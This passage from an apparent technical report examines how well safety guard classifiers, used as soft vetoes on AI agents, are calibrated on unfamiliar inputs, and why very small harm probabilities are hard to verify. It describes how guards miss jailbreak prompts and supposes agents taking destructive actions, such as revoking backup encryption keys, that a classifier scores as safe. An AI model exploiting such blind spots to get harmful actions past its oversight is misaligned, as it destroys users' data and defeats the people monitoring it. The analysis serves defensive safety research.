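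For the server agent, a similar scheme could give 1 point for a useful action, −1,000 for a harmful one and 0 for asking the administrator. If one training action in 100 is harmful, the average reward for acting is about −9, so the agent asks when its predictions drift to the average. If one in 10,000 is harmful, the average is about +0.9, so the agent acts in the same situation. A cautious default therefore requires enough harmful examples or a large enough penalty.

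A designer who wants to keep the product rule could instead change the default by giving harmful examples more weight in training. Giving them 999 times the total weight of safe examples would, in principle, set the default to 0.001. It would also subtract 6.9 from the log-odds that a balanced classifier gives to familiar actions, but a clearly safe action with a log-odds of 10 would still score 0.96. However, in Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis, the bias depends on the training examples nearest the boundary between the classes. If those include as many safe examples as harmful ones, the default may stay near 0.5 despite the weighting.

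Even a default of 0.001 doesn't change the agent's choice when all its options are unfamiliar, because it lowers every product by the same factor. Kang and colleagues' system avoids this because declining keeps its value of 0 while the other predictions fall. The product rule needs a similar fallback, a familiar option that the classifier scores near 1. If the server agent can always ask the administrator, and asking scores 0.999, the agent will choose an unfamiliar action that scores 0.001 only if it is more than 999 times as useful as asking.

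## Measured calibration of guard models on unfamiliar cases

Most of the evidence on unfamiliar inputs so far comes from image classifiers. Since 2024, several studies have directly measured the calibration of guard models, which read text. They usually report expected calibration error (ECE), the gap between confidence and accuracy, given here in percentage points. They also report F1, which combines the share of harmful cases that the guard catches with the share of its warnings that are right. F1 is 100% only if the guard makes no errors.

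### Nine guards on public datasets

Liu and colleagues also measured the calibration of the nine guards they had tested with a blank prompt, using 12 public datasets of user prompts and chatbot responses. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4 points, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4. Liu and colleagues note that an ECE above 10 points usually counts as poor calibration.

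Calibration error varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4 points on one set of prompts and 33.8 on another. Llama-Guard's ranged from 9.0 to 68.1 points, the latter on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. A guard that chooses between two labels is always at least 50% confident in its choice, so underconfidence can't produce a gap of more than 50 points. Llama-Guard must therefore have confidently labelled many of these harmful requests as safe, which means acceptability scores near 1 in a product rule.

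On prompts designed to get past a chatbot's safety training, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9 points, which Liu and colleagues take as a warning about its reliability in real use. On the usual definitions, these figures imply that the guard was mostly underconfident. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most about 13% of its verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most about 13 points of the ECE. At least 21 points must therefore come from correct verdicts given with too little confidence, and the guard's average confidence was below 79%. If a guard is 79% confident that a prompt is harmful, the prompt's acceptability score is 0.21, a veto strength of less than 5. A soft veto would therefore have been weak on these prompts, even though a filter that blocked everything rated above 50% likely to be harmful would have worked well.

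Calibration also varied with the chatbot that wrote the response. Llama-Guard's ECE was 10.5 points on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4 on responses from Solar. Llama-Guard's developers had trained it on responses from Llama models, which may explain part of the difference, although the newer Llama-Guard3 had an ECE of 27.4 on the same Llama 2 responses. Replacing an agent's language model could therefore change the strength of the veto even if the classifier stays the same.

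Liu and colleagues then tried to correct the guards' probabilities without retraining. They chose a temperature on one dataset and applied it to the others. This lowered Llama-Guard's average ECE on prompts from 28.5 to 26.3 and WildGuard's from 14.4 to 14.0, but raised MD-Judge's on responses from 11.4 to 14.5. Contextual calibration, which corrects for a guard's answer to a blank input, helped most of the guards on prompts, but it raised WildGuard's ECE on prompts to 24.1 and MD-Judge's on responses to 33.3. No correction brought any guard's average ECE below 11.4, MD-Judge's uncorrected average on responses.

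### The same harm in another format

An attempt to leak customer data can reach a guard as a user's message or as one tool call in a long log of an agent's actions. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a change of format affects Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small open guard. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was between 2 and 9 points on eight standard tests with prompts and responses, but between 39 and 50 points on three unfamiliar formats. It made about 18 errors for every unsafe agent log it caught.

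Pham and colleagues retrained the guard on 1,000 public safety cases. A language model rewrote each case as a conversation, agent logs and logs of several agents working together, which gave about 8,500 examples. Part of the training pulled the network's internal representations of different versions of the same case closer together. The table shows ECE in points, with F1 in brackets.

| Guard | Agent logs | Agent logs judged by a written policy | Interactions judged by a custom policy |
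|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.2 (9.8%) | 41.4 (4.3%) | 39.5 (56.7%) |
| Retrained, no calibration | 26.4 (66.0%) | 38.1 (66.8%) | 25.4 (74.8%) |
| Retrained, temperature scaling | 22.4 (65.9%) | 20.7 (64.7%) | 12.3 (74.8%) |
| Retrained, asymmetric loss | 7.9 (66.4%) | 10.0 (64.8%) | 5.9 (74.9%) |

The asymmetric loss adds a penalty during training. For each version of a case, the target confidence is the average probability that the guard gives to the correct label on other versions of the same case. The loss penalises confidence more than 0.05 above this target twice as heavily as confidence more than 0.05 below it. This worked better than temperature scaling on all three formats. It also slightly outperformed Thermometer, which uses a second network to predict the temperature and had an ECE of between 9.0 and 12.6 points.

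The loss improved the guard's confidence but hardly changed its decisions, so it didn't help the guard find harms it had missed. Despite its asymmetry, the loss gives the same penalty to a guard that is overconfident that an action is harmful as to one that is equally overconfident that an action is safe. A veto needs a heavier penalty for the second mistake, because only that one lets harm through. If the target is 1, the penalty is zero for any confidence from 0.95 upwards. For an action that the guard labels harmful, this range covers every veto strength above 20. Whether the score is 0.05 or 0.000001 still depends on the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

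Better calibration made thresholds more dependable. In another test, Pham and colleagues had the guard pass uncertain cases to a reviewer. They set the confidence threshold so that the guard would decide at least 80% of familiar cases itself. On the new formats, the guard trained with the asymmetric loss still decided 73% to 78% of cases, while the guard trained without it decided only 34% to 42%. The guard trained without the loss was more accurate on the cases it decided, with an F1 of 88% on agent logs compared with 75% for the other guard, because it kept only the cases it found easiest.

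Specialised guards did not solve the problem. AgentDoG-4B, trained on agent logs, had the highest F1 on them (71%) but an ECE of 34 points. PolicyGuard-4B reached an F1 of 88% on logs judged by a written policy but only 7% on the other agent logs. Every open guard that Pham and colleagues tested had an ECE above 30 points on at least one of the three formats.

### Asking which label explains the text

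Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, changed how the guard computes its score. Instead of predicting a label from the text, their LLaDA-Guard works out which label makes the text more likely. It uses a language model that fills in hidden words from the words around them. The procedure shows the model the label "unsafe", hides a random 15% of the words, and records the probability that the model gives to the actual words. It then does the same with the label "safe", and averages over three random selections of words for each label. The score is

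log-odds of harm = ln P(text | unsafe) − ln P(text | safe)

By Bayes' rule, this is the correct log-odds if safe and unsafe texts are equally common and both likelihoods are accurate. If unsafe texts are rare, the designer still has to apply the class-balance correction.

Lek and colleagues argue that a guard trained only to predict a label can rely on a few telltale phrases, whereas their method has to account for the whole text. When they revealed prompts a tenth at a time, the ordinary guards often jumped from a low probability of harm to near certainty as soon as one suspicious phrase appeared. LLaDA-Guard's probability changed more gradually. A guard that relies on such phrases can give very low acceptability scores to familiar harms and still give a high score to a new harm described in ordinary words.

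Selecting the hidden words at random adds noise. The method multiplies the evidence from those words by about 6.7 to represent the whole text, but any particular word has a 61% chance of being in none of the three selections, although the model can still use it as context for other words. An error of 2.3 in the log-odds changes a strong veto tenfold, so two runs on the same action could produce quite different vetoes. Lek and colleagues found that averaging over more selections improved calibration but required more computation.

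The guards were tested on seven datasets kept out of LLaDA-Guard's training. The table shows six of the 13 guards. The last column is the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts, such as "how to kill a mosquito", that each guard correctly passed.

| Guard | ECE (points) | Cross-entropy | F1 | Harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.75 | 0.33 | 84.9% | 87.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.51 | 0.47 | 78.1% | 94.8% |
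| WildGuard | 10.91 | 0.48 | 84.8% | 77.0% |
| NemoGuard | 12.63 | 0.50 | 83.2% | 80.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.74 | 1.69 | 75.8% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.84 | 0.48 | 82.8% | 80.2% |

LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE, less than a point below Llama Guard 3's, but its ECE on individual datasets ranged from 2 to 16 points. Lek and colleagues also counted the errors each guard made with more than 90% confidence, and LLaDA-Guard made fewer than Qwen3Guard. This count gives equal weight to harmful texts with acceptability scores above 0.9 and safe texts with scores below 0.1.

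It is less clear that the new scoring method caused the better calibration. When Lek and colleagues had the same trained model predict the label directly, it separated harmful from safe texts less well on all five datasets they compared. But they did not report the calibration error for this version, so the training data or the underlying model could account for some of the gain.

The cross-entropy column is more informative about a veto than the ECE, because cross-entropy has no upper limit on the penalty for a confident error. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard have almost the same ECE, but Llama Guard 4's cross-entropy is more than three times as high, and worse than the 0.69 that a guard would get by answering 50% every time. Llama Guard 4's average squared error is 0.127, so at most 12.7% of its verdicts can have been completely confident and wrong. If those errors account for nearly all of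 the cross-entropy, their average penalty was about 13, which corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of roughly one in 600,000. This rough estimate doesn't separate missed harms from false alarms, and it depends on how the software handled probabilities that round to zero. Still, it suggests that a guard with an ordinary ECE can produce extreme probabilities that are badly wrong.

The guards that raised the fewest false alarms were not the best at finding harm. Llama Guard 3 and 4 passed more than 93% of the harmless prompts but had lower F1 scores than the others in the table. ShieldGemma 27B passed 98% but had an F1 of 36%. LLaDA-Guard was a reasonable compromise, although it flagged one harmless prompt in eight. In another test, on harmless prompts that contained words typical of attacks, LLaDA-Guard flagged none, while Granite Guardian flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one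 such word and 10.6% of those with three.

False alarms can also weaken a veto on harmful options. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. Switching to the unsafe prompt raised the share of responses that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe by 42 percentage points. The increase was 6 points for LLaDA-Guard and zero for ShieldGemma, which uses separate instructions for prompts and responses. Only the ratio between two options' acceptability scores matters, so a harmful request that lowers the safe response's score makes the harmful response more likely to be chosen.

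ECE also depends on how researchers convert a guard's labels into probabilities. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, Lek and colleagues report an ECE of 28.8 points for Qwen3Guard 0.6B, while Pham and colleagues report 4.5. The studies may have treated the guard's middle label, "controversial", differently. In *Baszta*, a technical report from the company Billennium, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) found that counting "controversial" as unsafe raised this guard's F1 from 26% to 62% and its false-alarm rate from 8% to 47% on 23,539 Polish social media posts. The designer of a soft veto must also decide whether the acceptability score should include the probability of the middle label.

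### When the ranking survives but the probabilities do not

*Baszta* mainly describes a Polish safety classifier that gives separate probabilities for five categories of harm. Its training texts were mostly statements. Górski and colleagues tested it on 520 adversarial prompts, mostly instructions to a chatbot. In an early version, the average probability of harm for harmful texts fell to between a quarter and a third of its level on familiar data.

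| Category | Harmful cases among the 520 | Average probability, familiar data | Average probability, new prompts | Ranking (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 505 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| Sexual content | 18 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| Self-harm | 31 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.94 |

The AUC is the chance that a random harmful case gets a higher probability of harm than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ranking stayed good for sexual content and self-harm even though the probabilities had collapsed, which Górski and colleagues interpret as a failure of calibration rather than discrimination. They make an exception for crime, where the ranking was also weak. The samples were small, with 18 cases of sexual content and only 15 prompts that did not involve crime.

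Under a soft veto, a harmful text with the average probability would have had a veto strength between 4 and 6 on familiar data, but less than 1.4 on the new prompts. The classifier failed because it underestimated harm, not because it was overconfident. Górski and colleagues attribute the underestimation to a training loss that gives less weight to easy examples.

Recalibrating the early version on familiar data barely helped. Platt scaling raised its average F1 across categories from 0.18 to 0.22, and a more flexible method did no better. Choosing a separate threshold for each category raised F1 to 0.60 on the new prompts, but the thresholds were chosen using the labels of those same prompts. For a later version, Górski and colleagues fitted thresholds and temperatures on 172 labelled prompts and tested them on the other 348. F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.60 with thresholds alone, and to 0.70 with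 temperatures as well. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.70 runs from 0.49 to 0.80 because some categories have so few cases.

Górski and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling transfers to the new data. However, a temperature doesn't change the order of the scores within a category, so a threshold alone could have produced the same decisions. The additional gain must come from how the procedure chose its thresholds, perhaps because the temperature spread out very small scores that the search could not otherwise separate. The temperatures also slightly worsened the classifier's calibration, raising its ECE from 9.2 to 10.7 points, although they reduced its average squared error. The rescaling improved yes-or-no decisions, but a soft veto uses the probabilities themselves.

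Górski and colleagues report another defect in the improved settings. Because the new prompts included almost no safe text, the fitted threshold for crime was so low that the classifier flagged every safe text as criminal. Refitting on a balanced dataset reduced false alarms on safe text to 5.5%, but F1 on the adversarial prompts fell to 0.50. They found no setting that did well on both.

Adding suitable training examples worked better than recalibration. After Górski and colleagues added 340 artificial crime prompts written as instructions, the average probability of harm for crime rose from 0.19 towards 0.55. Even at 0.55, the veto strength is only 2.2. More importantly, both this remedy and fitting thresholds on labelled prompts require someone to know what the new cases look like.

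A designer without such examples could train a second model to judge whether the guard's verdict is correct. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests this approach on 13 datasets withheld from training. All the second models did better than assuming the guard is always right, but none was well calibrated, and even the best combination had an average ECE of 20.6 points.

### From new formats to new harms

Most of these tests changed the source, wording or format of harmful text but kept to familiar kinds of harm. The Polish prompts belonged to the same five categories as the training data, and a dataset that wasn't used to train a guard can still contain many harms of the kinds it was trained on.

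Pham and colleagues list five ways an input can be new to a guard. One is a familiar format with a new safety domain, type of tool or way of causing harm. This is the closest of the five to a novel harm, and they did not test it. They say they do not claim robustness to entirely new safety domains or to tools their training data did not cover. Their results could support a veto on an agent that leaks data through an unfamiliar tool log, but are little evidence about an agent that finds a kind of damage nobody has labelled.

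A direct test would remove a whole category of harm from a guard's training data and then measure the guard's scores on that category. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) uses a similar design to find out whether pruning a model with examples of one harm also affects its behaviour on another. A judge model assigns each example to one or more categories. The researchers keep the examples that belong to the first category and not the second, check by hand that none of the second remain, and remove overlapping cases from the test data as well. These steps are necessary because one request can involve several harms. For example, a test of the server agent's classifier would prove very little if it withheld "attacks on backups" from training but kept requests to destroy encryption keys.

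The study attributes harmful responses to a mechanism shared across types of harm. If guards also recognised harm through features common to many types, they might give low scores to types they had never seen. But a model can detect harmful text through a different mechanism from the one that produces it, so guards would need to be tested separately.

Such a test would also have to report very small scores. With the usual ten bins, ECE puts every verdict above 90% confidence into one group, so it barely measures calibration in the range that matters most for a veto. The count of overconfident errors also starts at 90%, and the asymmetric loss doesn't count differences of less than 0.05. The classifier has to score the fraud below 0.00099 to stop the trading agent. None of these guard studies measured how often a novel harm gets a score below 0.01, or whether actions with such scores are harmful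 as often as the scores imply.

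## Why very small probabilities are hard to check

Suppose a guard model gives each action in a large group a one-in-a-million probability of harm. To check this figure, someone has to label actions from the group and count the harmful ones. The count will almost always be zero, which is also consistent with many other rates, some much higher.

### What a clean test proves

If the true rate of harm is p, then n independent cases contain no harm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

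(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no harm in n cases can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, because at any higher rate at least one harm would have turned up at least 95% of the time. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes three million labelled cases with no harm among them. If one case is harmful, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same test needs about 4.7 million cases.

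Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A test of 1,000 queries with no failures is consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%, or three million failures in every billion queries. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when a rate is far below 1/n, the average over n samples is almost always zero, so it cannot distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. A test of n queries with no failures therefore cannot by itself justify believing that the failure rate is much below 3/n.

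The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, that they come from the same distribution as the cases the classifier sees in use, and that the labels are right. Three million cases generated from 3,000 templates may provide little more evidence than 3,000 independent cases. If annotators recognise only half of the harms they see, the bound doubles to 6/n. If they wrongly mark one safe action in 10,000 as harmful, three million safe cases produce 300 false labels, which someone has to recheck.

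A soft veto depends mostly on a different rate, the share of harmful actions that get high acceptability scores. Only harmful cases can be used to measure it. In the earlier example of a sampling agent, keeping harmful choices to one in a million required that no more than about one in 100,000 of the harmful actions score 0.9. Demonstrating that would take 300,000 harmful test cases, all scored near zero. For a new kind of harm with 20 known examples, even a perfect result only shows that the classifier misses fewer than 14% of such cases.

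### Measures that barely register the tail

ECE, the usual measure in the guard-model studies, barely changes when very small probabilities are wrong. Suppose a classifier gives 1% of inputs a harm probability of 0.0001 when the true rate among them is 0.01. It underestimates these risks a hundredfold, but the gap of 0.0099 affects only 1% of predictions, so it adds about 0.01 percentage points to the ECE. LLaDA-Guard's average ECE, the lowest in its comparison, was almost 900 times as large.

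Even that small signal can vanish, because the usual wide bins group these predictions with many others. If they make up 1% of a bin and the other 99% overestimate harm by 0.0001, the two errors cancel and the ECE is zero.

The table shows how much several measures rise when 1% of predictions are wrong by a factor of 100. Log loss is another name for cross-entropy.

| Measure | 0.0001 predicted, 0.01 true | 0.000001 predicted, 0.0001 true |
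|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.000099 | 0.00000099 |
| Brier score | 0.00000098 | 9.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Log loss | 0.00036 | 0.0000036 |
| Distance from the diagonal on a log-scale plot | two powers of ten | two powers of ten |

Log loss is the most sensitive of the three averages. It adds 13.8 for a harm rated at one in a million and 6.9 for one rated at one in a thousand, whereas the Brier score adds almost exactly 1 for both. But because such harms are rare, the average still barely changes. Given that LLaDA-Guard's log loss was 0.33, an increase of 0.00036 would be too small to distinguish from sampling noise in a normal test.

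A reliability plot groups the predictions and compares each group's average prediction with the observed frequency. It shows the error much more clearly if both axes are logarithmic. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) recommends placing each point at the group's average prediction, because the centre of the bin can mislead when predictions are unevenly spread. This is especially important near zero, where a bin from 0 to 0.1 has its centre at 0.05 but might have an average prediction of 0.0001. A logarithmic axis cannot show a frequency of zero, so the plot should show the upper bound of 3/n for a group with no harms.

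The plot still needs enough data to show the error. With 10,000 test cases, the group in the first column of the table contains 100 cases and, on average, one harm. There is a 37% chance that it contains none, and then the plot doesn't show the error. With 100,000 cases, the tester can expect ten harms where the classifier predicted 0.1, which is decisive. The group in the second column requires ten million cases for equally decisive evidence. Hartmann's study of image recognition in poor light, which found a mismatch far below 1%, used ten million predictions per network.

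Researchers who estimate rare events need a measure that treats a hundredfold error alike at every scale. Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is

r − ln r − 1

The formula gives a penalty of 94 for a hundredfold underestimate and 3.6 for a hundredfold overestimate, whether the true rate is 0.01 or 0.000000001. The penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) adjust the formula to keep that penalty finite and to let the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

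Both losses work well on benchmarks where researchers already know the true rates. Someone testing a harm classifier, however, sees only whether each action was harmful. The Itakura–Saito loss has a version for such yes-or-no outcomes, but in it a single harmful action that the classifier gave a one-in-a-million chance of harm adds about a million to the total loss. The result of any practical test would depend on whether one or two such actions happened to turn up.

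### Tail calibration for measured quantities

Statisticians have a formal definition of calibration for extreme events. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, consider forecasts of a quantity Y, such as tomorrow's rainfall, where each forecast is a whole probability distribution. F(t) is the forecast probability that Y will be at most t. They split the forecast of an extreme into the chance that Y exceeds a high threshold t and the amount by which it does so. In the simplest version of their definition, a forecaster is tail calibrated if two conditions hold as t approaches the largest possible value of Y:

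occurrence: P(Y > t) / E[1 − F(t)] → 1

severity: P(Fₜ(Y − t) ≤ u | Y > t) → u, for every u between 0 and 1

The occurrence condition requires rainfall to exceed the threshold as often as the forecasts predict on average. In the severity condition, Fₜ is the forecast distribution of the excess over the threshold, given that rainfall exceeds it. For each day above the threshold, the tester uses Fₜ to compute the probability of an excess no larger than the one observed. These probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If most of them are near 1, the excesses are larger than the forecasts implied.

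A forecaster can meet either condition without the other. If the forecast probability of exceeding any high threshold is ten times too low, the forecast distribution of the excesses can still be right. Allen and colleagues also describe a "misinformed forecaster" who predicts an exponential distribution each day. The outcome is also exponential, but its rate is drawn independently of the forecaster's, from the same population. On average, the forecasts give the right chance of exceeding every threshold. But the largest outcomes tend to occur on days when the true distribution is unusually wide, and the forecaster doesn't know which days those are, so the forecasts greatly underestimate the excess.

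Ordinary calibration does not guarantee tail calibration. Allen and colleagues cite a proof that no proper scoring rule (one that gives the true distribution the best expected score) can distinguish the true distribution from a forecast with the wrong tail. They extend the proof to show that using a whole class of such rules does not help.

Training can improve tail calibration. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tested three kinds of model on UK wind speeds, from simple parametric formulas to generative neural networks. None was tail calibrated after standard training, and the more flexible models did not solve the problem. Wessel and colleagues then added a penalty for tail miscalibration to the training loss:

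loss = average score + γ × tail miscalibration

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Forecasts of extreme winds became more reliable, but overall calibration and accuracy got worse. Since no dataset reaches the limit in Allen and colleagues' definition, Wessel and colleagues check both conditions at a finite threshold.

These results do not carry over directly to a harm classifier, because they concern real-valued outcomes. The classifier predicts a yes or a no, so there is no threshold to raise or excess to measure. A designer could instead have the model forecast the amount of damage, such as the number of customer records an action will destroy. The acceptability score would then be the forecast probability that the damage stays below a set limit. Both conditions would apply, and the forecast would also provide the severity estimate that the product rule lacks. But annotators would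 have to supply amounts of damage instead of yes-or-no labels.

If the classifier keeps its yes-or-no labels, only the occurrence condition has a natural counterpart. Writing p̂ for the predicted probability of harm, it would be

P(harm | p̂ < ε) / E[p̂ | p̂ < ε] → 1 as ε → 0

This condition requires the number of harms among the actions that the classifier rates safest to match the predicted number. It avoids the dilution that makes ECE insensitive, but it doesn't reduce the amount of data needed. If ε is one in a million, a tester would need more than ten million labelled cases from that group to expect ten harms.

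### The chance that the estimate itself is wrong

If testing cannot establish a tiny probability, confidence in it has to come from the method that produced it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, analyse what this means for scientific reports about possible catastrophes. A report's figure is the probability of the catastrophe X given that the report's argument is sound. If A stands for a sound argument, the full probability is

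P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

Suppose the report gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening when the argument is flawed, its full probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

The same formula applies to a classifier that gives every action in some group a harm probability of 0.000001. Suppose one action in 1,000 is of a kind it cannot judge, and 10% of those are harmful. The true average is

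0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000101

or about 100 times the classifier's figure. About 99% of this risk comes from the actions it cannot judge. If further training lowered the risk on the other actions to one in a billion, the total would still be 0.0001. The two assumed numbers are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them very closely. With 1% harm among the unfamiliar actions, the true risk would still be 11 times the classifier's figure.

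A one-in-a-thousand chance of serious error is a modest estimate by the standards of other fields. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They put the rate of dosing errors in hospitals, where mistakes can kill, at about 1% to 2%. They say an argument can fail because of a bad theory, a bad model or a wrong calculation. For a safety classifier, the theory might be that the training cases resemble those in use, the model is the trained network, and the calculation is the code that turns the network's output into a score. Bugs in code can go unnoticed for a long time if they appear only in rare conditions. One of their examples is a search routine in the standard Java libraries, which contained a bug for nine years that appeared only with very large lists.

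One objection is that uncertainty about an argument could just as well mean that the risk is lower than estimated. Ord and colleagues agree in general, but when the estimate is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. If a classifier is almost certain that an action is harmful, the same doubt weakens the veto. As with other calibration errors, this is much less dangerous than missing a harm.

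Ord and colleagues argue that a second, independent argument helps establish a very small risk, because two arguments are less likely to fail together than one is to fail alone. This is their answer to the objection that no amount of work is enough, since any argument could be flawed. If a second classifier also cannot judge one action in 1,000, and its failures are independent of the first one's, only one action in a million defeats both. If 10% of those actions are harmful, they add a risk of 0.0000001. But two networks trained on the same examples are unlikely to fail independently. If the second cannot judge half of the actions that defeat the first, the added risk is 0.00005, which is still half of what it was with one classifier.

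*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to legal disputes over physics experiments. It cites a physicist's spoken estimate of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. The risk would be safe to ignore if that estimate were right, but the chance that it is wrong is far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰. A classifier can produce a similarly tiny probability from log-odds of about 92, and the size of that probability is no better a guide to its reliability.

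### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

The rule of three applies to plain random sampling, and other methods need far fewer cases. Importance sampling draws cases from an altered distribution in which the rare event is common, then weights each case by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose an event has a true rate of one in a million, so that 1,000 plain random samples would almost certainly miss it. If the altered distribution makes every way the event can happen 100,000 times as likely, about 100 of 1,000 samples will contain the event, and each of those gets a weight of 0.00001. The estimated rate is then about 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million.

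Wu and Hilton tested this on small language models with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often a model would give a particular token the highest probability on random strings of tokens. The true rates, measured with about 4.3 billion samples, ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Two versions of importance sampling searched for inputs that produced the token. A third method extrapolated from the model's internal activations without searching. It split each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part as though they were independent, which turned n samples into n² artificial ones. All three did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

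Wu and Hilton got that ranking after fitting a correction to each method's estimates using the known true rates, which no one would have in practice. When Parulekar and Liu left out the correction, importance sampling often estimated zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no input that produced them. The activation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially at the lowest rates, though in a safety test overestimating is usually better than underestimating.

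Parulekar and Liu's own method uses splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. The method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token, makes variations of them, and repeats. Its estimates were less biased than the older activation method's but more scattered, with some severe underestimates. Parulekar and Liu used the same small models and describe the results as diagnostic evidence that cannot certify safety. The benchmark's reference rates are also uncertain. At a rate of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion samples contain about four hits, which gives a standard error of 48%.

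Later studies applied these ideas to larger models and more realistic failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a chatbot would comply with each of 313 harmful requests if asked repeatedly. They altered the chatbot's internal activations to make it less safe, sampled answers from the altered version, and weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original was to give it. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

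Their plain sampling also shows how much a small test can miss. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random answers per request, it had complied at least once with 74%. However, a classifier decided which answers were harmful, and even rare mistakes add up over 10,000 answers. If each safe answer had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrongly flagged, the classifier would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the chatbot never complied.

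Splitting also works on commercial models that return only their answers. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to estimate how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers, and how often the ten open models among them repeat themselves. Some estimates needed only about 200 evaluations. The prompts came from an artificial distribution based on another model's vocabulary, and changing that distribution changed the estimates substantially, so Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the figures as rates in actual use.

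Jones and colleagues extrapolate instead. They measure the probability p that each query produces a given bad output, and study how the highest p grows with the number of queries. According to extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, −ln p for the worst query should often fall as a power of the number of queries. If the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, then −ln p has halved. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of 0.01 and the worst in 100,000 a probability of 0.1. Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

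Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts on queries asking for instructions to make dangerous substances, using test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 later queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. The first method is accurate enough to be useful to a developer who has seen no failures yet. But the test queries and the later ones came from the same source, and Jones and colleagues say they did not study what happens when the kind of query changes.

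### Harms that nobody has sampled

All these methods need a rule for deciding whether the event has happened, such as checking for a particular token or keyword, measuring the length of an answer or using a classifier's label. If the rule doesn't detect a harm, that harm adds nothing to the estimate, however many samples the tester draws. Suppose the server agent's developer uses importance sampling to estimate how often the agent takes harmful actions, and uses the safety classifier to label them. If the classifier labels revoking the backups' encryption key as safe, the estimate will leave out the same harmful actions that escape the veto.

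Even with a perfect labelling rule, the estimate can miss dangers the developer doesn't know about. Suppose deleting backups has a rate of one in a million and revoking the key has a rate of one in 100,000. The altered distribution makes deletions common, because the developer knows about them, but leaves revocations as rare as before. A run of 1,000 samples then has only a 1% chance of including a revocation. If it includes none, the estimate will be close to one in a million, with a small standard error, while the true total is 11 times as high. Extrapolation has the same weakness, because a trend fitted to queries about known dangers gives no information about a separate kind of failure that appears only at a larger scale.

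Wu and Hilton's activation method is more promising because it needs a definition of the event but no examples of it. They illustrate the advantage with a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code of fixed length. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but estimating the code's probability is easy by treating the output as random. They suggest applying such methods to a distribution of inputs broad enough to include anything the system might encounter in use. So far, researchers have tested activation methods only on single tokens in very small models.

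Developers may therefore be able to estimate how often a classifier misses a harm that nobody has seen, if someone can define that harm. For the server agent, the developer could run each action on a copy of the server and check whether the data can still be restored. That test would label the key revocation as harmful even with no earlier example, and the developer could then use rare-event methods to estimate how often the classifier misses actions that destroy data. The test would not detect an action that leaks the data but leaves the backups intact.

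## How searching for the best option finds the classifier's mistakes

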